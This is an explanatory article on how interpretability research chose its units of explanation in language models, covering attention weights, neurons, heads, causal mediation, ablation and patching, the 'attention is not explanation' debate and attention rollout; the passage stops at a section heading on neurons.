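# Which part of the model to explain: how interpretability research chose its components, and what the choices missed

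## The parts of a transformer and how an explanation is tested

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. The networks are too large to describe number by number, so every study starts by choosing a part to describe. That part is the study's unit of explanation, and the choice limits what the study can find.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example of why researchers study a model's internals. A language model that refuses a user's request might be relying on an internal representation of toxicity, or only on the mention of a particular demographic group. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which it is. The difference matters because a model that relies on toxicity itself is much more likely to behave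 well on new requests.

Over about ten years, interpretability researchers shifted their focus from attention weights to single neurons, then to groups of attention heads, then to learned directions called features and networks of those features. In 2025 and 2026, some returned to neurons. All of these units are parts of the transformer, the architecture of nearly every current language model, or are derived from its parts.

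### One sentence through a transformer

After "The keys on the table", a good next word is "are", which agrees with "keys" rather than with the nearer noun, "table". To predict it, the model has to move the information that "keys" is plural from the second position to the fifth, where it computes its prediction.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked mostly with small models whose rows held 768 numbers. In large models, a row can hold tens of thousands.

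That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every later component takes the vector as input, computes an output and adds it to the vector. Leaving aside normalisation, which rescales the vector before a component uses it, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus all outputs so far. The components are arranged in layers (96 in GPT-3), each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

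An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies the stream at each position by learned matrices to get a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. In a simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the head's output at position i is:

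> outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) and sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m

The sums run over the current position and all earlier ones, and m is the length of the query vector. The formula for a is the softmax function, which turns the scores s into positive numbers that add up to 1, called attention weights. For example, a head at "table" might give "keys" a weight of 0.8 and each of the other four tokens 0.05. If the value vectors are of similar magnitude, the vector that the head adds to the stream at "table" then consists mostly of the value vector of "keys". The value vectors contain the information that the head moves, and the queries and keys determine which tokens it comes from.

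The MLP block handles each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, so 3,072 for a stream of 768. Its output is also a weighted sum:

> MLP output = Σᵤ nᵤ wᵤ, where nᵤ = g(x · rᵤ)

Here x is the residual stream, g is a nonlinear function (such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and rᵤ and wᵤ are two vectors that training has fixed for neuron u. Only the activation n changes with the text, so the neuron can only add more or less of wᵤ. In the example, a neuron that responds to plural subjects might add a vector that favours "are".

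After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logit of "are" is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original embedding. A researcher can calculate each term directly, but it covers only that component's direct effect on the logit. A head in layer 2 can also change what a neuron in layer 9 does, and the head's term leaves that out.

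Anyone who can run the model and record its intermediate values can see the attention weights, the output of each head, the activation of each neuron, and the residual stream, without training anything extra. The individual numbers may or may not mean anything.

### Neurons and directions

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues sort the vectors in a transformer by whether they have a *privileged basis*, meaning that something in the architecture gives a reason to expect features to line up with single coordinates. They list only tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having one. MLP activations qualify because g acts on each neuron separately. No comparable operation acts on the residual stream, so one could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that connects to it, and get a model with the same outputs but different coordinates.

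Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained model and found that its prediction error barely changed. Still, real models don't fit the theory exactly. Tim Dettmers had found stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other, and Elhage et al. counted 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They suspected the cause was Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reported that the effect disappears when simpler gradient descent replaces Adam. The outliers seem to be a by-product of training, and are a weak reason to read the stream one coordinate at a time.

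Researchers can instead read a vector of activations along a direction, which is a weighted combination of its coordinates. Mueller and colleagues write this as d = αh₁ + βh₂ + … + b, where the h's are activations and the constants α, β and b stay the same for every text. In a well-known example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a gender direction.

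Even among MLP neurons, a concept may not correspond to a single neuron. Suppose a pair of neurons has activations (5, 3) and (2, 0) on two texts with plural nouns, and (3, 5) and (0, 2) on two texts with singular nouns. No cut-off on the first neuron separates plural from singular, because its activation is 5 and 2 on the plural texts and 3 and 0 on the singular ones. The second neuron fails in the same way. But the first activation minus the second is 2 on both plural texts and −2 on both singular ones, so a direction that matches neither neuron separates them exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this might be common because a network may store more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions.

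With two neurons the weights are easy to guess. With 768 coordinates there are infinitely many possible weightings, and the model does not contain a list of the useful ones. Someone has to supply them, by subtracting two vectors, by training a classifier on labelled examples, or by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Neurons come as a finite list that a researcher can work through one by one. (Usage varies here. Mueller and colleagues call any coordinate of a layer's vector a neuron, while Ferrando and colleagues keep the word for the hidden units of the MLP block.)

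### Mediators and the indirect effect

A researcher might find a neuron that is active on every plural subject and silent on every singular one. This correlation doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron to choose its verb. Probes have the same limitation. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to recover some property, such as grammatical number, from a model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues point out that even an almost perfectly accurate probe is not evidence that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes.

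Mueller and colleagues organise their whole survey around interventions of this kind. They borrow the idea of a mediator from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework that Judea Pearl and others developed. A mediator is an intermediate quantity through which a cause affects an outcome. In a language model the cause is the input text, the outcome is the prediction, and any layer, head, neuron or direction in between is a candidate. The *indirect effect* measures how much a candidate V matters:

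> IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

Here x is the input and m is a number that summarises the output. V takes the value v when the model runs normally, and v′ is a replacement. The "do" marks a value the experimenter set by hand.

For the sentence about the keys, m is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". The replacement values come from a second run on "The key on the table", which has the same number of tokens and differs only in having a singular subject. The probabilities below are invented.

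| Run | "are" | "is" | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys on the table", untouched | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "The key on the table", untouched | 0.08 | 0.62 | −0.54 |
| "The keys on the table", head A's output from the "key" run | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "The keys on the table", neuron B's activation from the "key" run | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

The indirect effect of head A is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Changing the whole input moves m by 1.04, so replacing this one head produces about 43% of the full change. Neuron B has an indirect effect of 0.01, so even if it tracks plural subjects perfectly, the model hardly depends on it for this prediction. The effects of all the components may not add up to 1.04, because components interact. Comparing signs across papers requires checking the order of subtraction, which differs even between the survey's own diagram and its formula.

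### Ablation and patching

The experiment in the table uses activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy". Replacing the output of one MLP block with its output from a run on "Paris is in" changes the answer to "France". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that researchers can patch a whole layer, a head or a single neuron in the same way. They can also either disrupt a normal run with an activation from another input or restore a corrupted run with an activation from a normal one.

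Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on a randomly drawn text.

Testing with a matched pair of inputs, such as "key" and "keys", finds only the components that respond to grammatical number and misses the others the task requires. Ablation doesn't require anyone to write pairs, and it finds more components, including some that have little to do with the question. Mueller and colleagues describe a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it may make "is" less likely relative to "are", but this doesn't explain how the model makes verbs agree with subjects in general. Setting a neuron to zero is also a poor way to remove it. If its value is normally around 4, setting it to 0 gives later layers a value they rarely receive, which may itself cause some of the damage. Setting the neuron to its average value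 is less likely to cause this problem.

Patching and ablation can disagree about the same component. Suppose a model predicts "are" whenever a score exceeds 1, and two heads each add 2 to that score on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones. Patching either head from the plural run into the singular run raises the total from 0 to 2, so the prediction flips to "are". Ablating either head in the plural run lowers the total from 4 to 2, so the model still predicts "are". Each head therefore looks sufficient under patching but dispensable under ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist in an idealised model and that, without further assumptions, neither measurement puts a limit on the other. A null result from ablating one component at a time is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing. In real models,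 other attention heads also sometimes compensate when an experimenter disables one.

An indirect effect is also specific to an input. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that it can be computed exactly for one fixed text and one fixed replacement. But exact scores vary so much between inputs that the paper treats a component's effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property. Averaging over many texts helps, but the result then depends on which texts were chosen. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the choice of texts, the replacement value and the output measure among the decisions that studies often leave implicit.

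### Layers, heads, neurons and directions compared

How a researcher can search the candidate components depends on how many there are. A model might, for example, have a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block of 3,072 neurons.

| Unit | How many | What one unit consists of | Patched runs to test each once, on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | 12 | 768 numbers per token | 12 |
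| Attention head | 144 | a vector per token, plus attention weights | 144 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | one number per token | 36,864 |
| Set of neurons | 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ − 1 | several numbers per token | out of reach |
| Direction | infinitely many | one number per token, after weighting | impossible without a learned shortlist |

When the list of components is finite, their indirect effects can be estimated without patching each one. For neurons, a single backward pass gives the slope of m with respect to every activation, and each slope is then multiplied by the difference between the activation and its replacement. If a neuron's activation is 2.0, its replacement is 0.5 and the slope is 0.04, the estimated effect is 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.06. The number of passes no longer grows with the number of neurons. The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with each activation, which is often untrue in a network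 full of nonlinear functions, so it works better for drawing up a shortlist than as a final test.

Mueller and colleagues also want a unit that uses as little of the network as possible (sparsity), covers a wide range of inputs (generality), explains the behaviour in question and little else (selectivity), and accurately reflects what the model computes (faithfulness). If the goal is an explanation, people must be able to understand it too.

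Full layers are easy to search, but testing them teaches a researcher almost nothing about how the model reaches its prediction. Everything passes through each layer, so replacing a layer's entire output with its value from another text produces the other text's prediction and the largest possible indirect effect. Heads are smaller and have the advantage of linking tokens to one another, but a head's output is a whole vector and usually serves several purposes. Neurons are smaller still, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore have no usable description.

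Directions do best on selectivity and readability but worse on faithfulness. Their weights come from an optimisation that the researcher ran, which may pick up something the model itself does not use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes two results that illustrate this problem. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a learned subspace (a set of directions) can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, although Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible learned mapping can match any network to any algorithm, so a good fit with such a mapping is not evidence that the network uses that algorithm. This particular objection does not apply to neurons and heads, because they are part of the model's architecture.

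Mueller and colleagues recommend different components for different purposes. They would start with learned directions to explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, and they suggest learned subspaces for checking a specific hypothesis. They think layers, heads or neurons may be enough for finding where to edit a model. When computing power is plentiful, they think neurons and heads are often not the best place to start in realistic models. They make exceptions for toy tasks and for cases where sparse autoencoders are likely to work badly or need too many resources to train.

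## Attention weights read as explanations, 2015–2020

The habit of explaining language models by their attention weights is older than the transformer. In 2014, a neural translation system typically consisted of two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. Long sentences came out badly, because a single vector had to hold everything. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector hⱼ for every source word and had the decoder compute a new mixture of them for each word i of the translation:

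> cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

A small network computes scores, and a softmax turns them into the weights α, as in a transformer. The network is trained with the rest of the system, without labels showing which English word matches which French one. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, adding attention raised the BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

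Attention also gave researchers weights they could inspect. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for four sentences as grids, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. The bright squares mostly ran down the diagonal, since the two languages share much of their word order. For "European Economic Area" they correctly ran the other way, because the French, "zone économique européenne", reverses the order of the words. When translating "the man", the model put weight on both English words to produce the French article "l'", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun after it. Three of the four sentences were chosen at random from the shorter test sentences, so the neat patterns were probably typical.

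Attention weights were appealing as explanations because the model already computes them for every prediction. They also add up to 1, so they look like shares of credit, and anyone can plot them as a heat map over the words. Transformers produced many more of these maps, and researchers built tools for browsing them. The best known is BertViz, which Jesse Vig introduced in 2019. It shows a sentence twice, side by side, and joins the tokens with lines that are bolder where the weight is larger.

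The encoder in the 2014 design read the sentence in both directions, so each hⱼ contained information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around position j. This caused trouble later because a large weight on "man" applied to the vector at that position, which also contained information from other words.

### What BERT's heads attend to

Vig reported observations made with the tool but did not measure how often they held. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) took such measurements on BERT, a Google transformer that sees the text on both sides of each token and learns by filling in masked words. Its base version has 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. Some heads followed very simple rules. Four put, on average, more than half of their attention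 on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

To look for grammar in attention, "What Does BERT Look At?" (2019) treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. Given a word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the largest weight. The paper scored these predictions against grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles and compared the results with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance from the given word, using whichever distance works best.

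| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Each row reports the best of 144 heads, which somewhat inflates the scores, but luck cannot explain a 47-point gap for direct objects. No head did well at grammar in general. Another head was fairly good at coreference, linking a mention such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, against 52% for matching the main word of each mention and 69% for a system of hand-written rules. Clark and colleagues also trained a classifier on the attention weights of all the heads together with word embeddings, and it found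 the right grammatical parent for 77% of words. The same classifier reached only 30% on a BERT with random weights above its embeddings, so most of the grammatical information came from BERT's training.

In layers 6 to 10, however, more than half of BERT's attention went to an uninformative token, the separator that marks the end of each passage. If attention had been spread evenly, the two separators in a typical input would have received about 1/64 of it. Clark and colleagues thought that a head probably attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. The head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, attends mostly to the separator from words that are not nouns. They thought this more likely than the separator collecting information about the passage for other heads to use, because attention *from* the separator should then be broad, and over 90% of it went to the separators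 themselves. The gradients also showed that, from layer 5 upwards, slightly more or less attention to the separator barely changed BERT's output.

Something like this is unavoidable with softmax, because the weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simplified theoretical model and finds that it shrinks under modified versions of the softmax. The brightest spot on a heat map may therefore be a token that received weight only because nothing relevant was available.

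### Removing heads

A head can have a recognisable attention pattern and still be useless. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, using translation transformers with 48 encoder heads. They first sorted the heads that seemed important into three roles. Positional heads put their largest weight on a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed a grammatical relation clearly better than a fixed-distance rule did. The third role belonged to one head in the first layer, which attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

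Then they multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, added a penalty for open gates to the training objective, and trained the encoder further. Nearly all the gates became fully open or fully closed. On a standard English–Russian benchmark, removing 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The heads with recognised roles were the last to be removed, and with 17 heads left every role was still present. This was better evidence than any attention map because it came from an intervention. But the extra training allowed the model to reorganise, and as heads disappeared some positional heads began to track grammar as well, so the surviving heads do not show exactly how the original model worked.

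Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In a translation model with 96 encoder heads, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference in only 8 cases, and in half of those the translations improved. Most layers worked adequately with only their best head. The clear exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the source sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.6 points from about 36.

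Removing many heads at once hurt performance more. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before scores dropped noticeably, but removing more made scores fall sharply. Most heads can therefore be removed individually but not together, as one would expect if heads duplicate one another's functions.

### Does a weight explain a prediction?

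Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, but many people who published heat maps wanted to explain a particular prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that second use in *Attention is not Explanation*. Instead of transformers, their main models used a recurrent encoder (an LSTM) that read the text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, spotting diagnoses in hospital notes, and answering questions.

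"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. It tested agreement by comparing the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes with each word, and by the effect of deleting each word. The comparisons used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and gradients, τ was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on telling baseball posts from hockey posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it rose to about 0.65 on both. This suggests that the disagreement comes less from attention than from the original encoder, which mixes information between words before attention is applied.

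For the second part, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and kept everything else fixed. The output often barely changed, even when the original weights had concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases.

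Such alternatives are easy to find because the prediction depends on the attention weights only through a weighted sum. In these classifiers the prediction is σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ), where αₜ is the attention weight on word t, sₜ is the score that the vector at that word would produce on its own, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose three words have scores of −5.0, −4.2 and −4.6 (the numbers are invented). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a total of −4.6, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. Both give a probability of 0.01, though no word is highlighted in both maps. If the encoder has spread the review's negative tone over every word's vector, nearly any weighting gives about the same prediction.

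An exception was the hospital notes of patients whom the model classed as diabetic. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot, presumably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, are decisive. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth and that the trained attention layer might never produce the alternative weights. Still, the experiment establishes that an attention map does not determine a prediction, so the map alone cannot show that the model made its prediction *because* of the highlighted words.

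Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance, whatever those inputs contain. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in the networks they examined most closely, which attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of texts.

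A single sentence might not matter much in a document that repeats its point, so Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Attention usually beat a random order, but gradients did better in every model with an encoder. In those models, the texts where gradients needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered the texts where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that attention is a worse guide when an encoder has mixed information between words. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

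### The reply, and what "explanation" means

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about weak correlations. They objected to the alternative weights because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, without a model that would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that such a search could be expected to succeed, since the average film review had 179 words to weight and the model output only one number. They proposed four checks for when attention can serve as an explanation.

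The first test fixed the weights so that every word counted equally. If the model does just as well this way, it never needed attention, and shuffling the weights proves little. The second test trained the same model eight times from different random starting values to see how much the weights vary anyway. They varied little for short film reviews but a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights for those patients less impressive.

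For the third check, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. The fourth was a fairer version of the search for alternatives. They trained a whole second model to imitate the first one's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible, minimising

> difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

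where λ sets how much the second term counts. They also gave weights from these adversarial models to the word-by-word model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at best 1.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word, equal weights | Word-by-word, LSTM's weights | Word-by-word, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
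| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

The two tasks at the bottom hardly need attention, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them. On the other four, the LSTM's weights helped the simpler model, and on three of those the adversarial weights worked much worse. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show whether the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words, which was Jain and Wallace's question.

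On that question the fourth check partly supports Jain and Wallace. Some adversarial models matched the original F1 scores while their attention differed by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. Searching separately for each text had exaggerated how far attention can move, but it can still move a long way. The result may be specific to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and could not get the attention to differ.

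Much of the disagreement was about what "explanation" meant. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which correctly describes how the model reached its output. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second, different explanation doesn't undermine the first, and the right test is to ask people, which neither paper did. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that it is a problem if very different weights give the same prediction. Clark and colleagues had a third purpose, which was to find out what BERT had learned. A head that reliably links objects to verbs is evidence of that, even if the head doesn't affect a particular prediction.

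*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that five years later neither side had definitive theoretical support. The experiments agree fairly well about the use that started the argument, which was highlighting words to show why a model made a prediction. The highlighting is sometimes right, especially when a few words determine the prediction, but a reader needs some other test to find out when.

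### The length of the vectors

The experiments so far changed the weights or compared them with something else. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked at what the weights multiply. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the size of a token's contribution is its weight times the length of its vector, measured after the head's last matrix has mapped the vector back to the dimension of the residual stream. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, so its contribution has length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A second token gets the remaining weight of 0.1, but its vector has length 5, so its contribution has length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much, but a heat map of the weights would show almost nothing but the first.

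Kobayashi and colleagues repeated Clark and colleagues' analysis of BERT on nearly the same Wikipedia data, and found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its attention weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). The product of weight and vector is therefore small, which supports the idea that attention to the separator acts as a no-op. They also found that BERT reduces the influence of very common words by shortening their vectors. A word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector but at only 0.06 with its attention weight, so an analysis of the weights alone would have missed the pattern.

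Kobayashi and colleagues then returned to matching words across languages, the problem on which attention maps were first used. For each English word in a German–English transformer, they took the source word with the largest attention weight as the match, and compared the results with human alignments. The error rate in the best layer was 29.8%. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to lowered the error rate to 25.0%, better than one established alignment program (28.4%) but worse than another (21.0%). These figures depend on matching source words to the English word the decoder has just read. When they used the word the decoder was about to write instead, the error rate was 47.7% with weights alone and 41.4% with weights times lengths.

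Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector has no effect on the prediction if no later component responds to it.

### Mixed tokens and attention rollout

Deep transformers have a further problem, already partly visible in recurrent encoders. Every layer mixes information between positions, so by layer 8 the vector at "table" also contains information from other tokens. In 2020, Gino Brunner and colleagues asked whether the original token can still be identified from its vector. They also proposed "effective attention", which leaves out the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. Such a part exists whenever a text is long enough. For example, if value vectors have 64 numbers and the text has 100 tokens, there are always ways to change the weights while keeping their total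 at 1 and the head's output the same.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Their method, attention rollout, first corrects for the residual stream by counting half of each new vector as the old one:

> A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Here W is a layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over the heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping what it had. Multiplying the matrices A of successive layers gives each original word's share in a later vector.

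In a two-layer example with the words "key" and "cabinets", "cabinets" gives "key" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2 in layer 1. After the correction, the new vector for "cabinets" is 0.4 "key" and 0.6 "cabinets". In layer 2, "cabinets" attends only to itself, so a heat map of that layer gives "key" a weight of 0. Rollout still gives "key" a share of 0.4, because the vector for "cabinets" entering layer 2 already contains it. Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could pass from each word to the top layer.

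Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. To measure a word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the prediction. The correlation between this measure and the raw attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, roughly zero in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. In the last layer, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 and flow 0.70. They also tested a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, this time using gradients to measure importance. There, rollout and flow did only slightly better than raw weights, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 compared with 0.09.

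Rollout makes strong assumptions by averaging over heads, always giving the residual stream half the credit, and leaving out the length of the value vectors and the MLP blocks. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that it favours the earliest tokens in models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most current language models. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and compared it with a new method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. At finding the passages relevant to answering a question, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the suppression method.

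Researchers still use attention maps. *GMAR* (2025) weights the attention heads by their gradients before applying rollout to vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses plain rollout because the attention matrices are part of the model's own computation, but notes that the resulting map is the same whichever class the model predicts. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) sorts the four heads of a small transformer into two roles by their attention patterns. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) has the most careful wording, since it defines "influence" as influence within the rollout calculation, not what actually happens to the model's hidden states.

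### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map shows which positions a head reads from, but not what information it takes from them, which depends on the value vectors. When a head at "table" gives "keys" a weight of 0.8, it could be copying the fact that "keys" is plural, that it is a noun, or that the text is about household objects. Kobayashi and colleagues' correction measures the length of the weighted vector the head moves from each position, but two vectors of the same length can contain completely different information.

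The MLP blocks don't appear on the attention map. By Michel and colleagues' rough estimate, attention accounts for only about a third of the parameters in the models they studied. If a head brings in the plural from "keys" and an MLP neuron then raises the score of "are", the map shows only the head's part.

An attention map also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. Each weight comes from comparing a query with a key, and many different comparisons can produce the same weight. The head at "table" might pick out "keys" because it is the subject, because it is plural, or because it is three places back. These rules give the same map for this sentence but different maps for others, so Clark and colleagues needed annotated text and a fixed-distance baseline to separate them. Such a test still doesn't identify which properties of the query and key produced the match. Later researchers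 studied this question by examining how heads work together, as in the induction heads of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), and then by tracing how attention patterns form.

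## Neurons in image models and the start of a second research community, 2015–2021

While some researchers were plotting attention weights, others were looking at single units inside networks and asking what each one responded to. Some of the best-known early examples in language came from recurrent networks, which update a memory vector as they read. In an LSTM, each coordinate of this vector is a cell with its own update rule:

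> new value = f × old value + i × g

Here f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old value the cell keeps and how much of a new value g it adds. The gates act on each cell separately, so a cell can hold one piece of information for a long time, which is a reason to look at cells one by one.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then coloured each character by the value of a single cell. One cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly until the line break, so it worked as a line-length counter. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger with deeper code indentation. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, even though training could pass error signals back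 over only 100 characters. The network had probably learned a rule on short quotations that also worked on long ones.

These plots show only correlations, so the network may not use the cell to close quotations. Researchers who studied grammar soon adopted the method. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) describes a cell that seemed to depend on the length of the expression it was processing, and warns that statistics on how often a cell's gates are open are hard to interpret.

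### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, went further by changing a cell's value. At OpenAI, they trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive. Then they trained a simple classifier on the units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that favours using few units. The classifier relied heavily on one unit. On film reviews, a cut-off on that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

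Radford and colleagues also had the model write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 lines such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. The reviews were random samples, but they came from an intervention, so they showed that the unit affects what the model writes.

The unit came from a model trained only on product reviews. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the units levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With the full dataset it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggested that the model was insensitive to qualities such as hospitality and location, which matter for a restaurant but not for a product. The model also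 did badly at judging whether two sentences had related meanings.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

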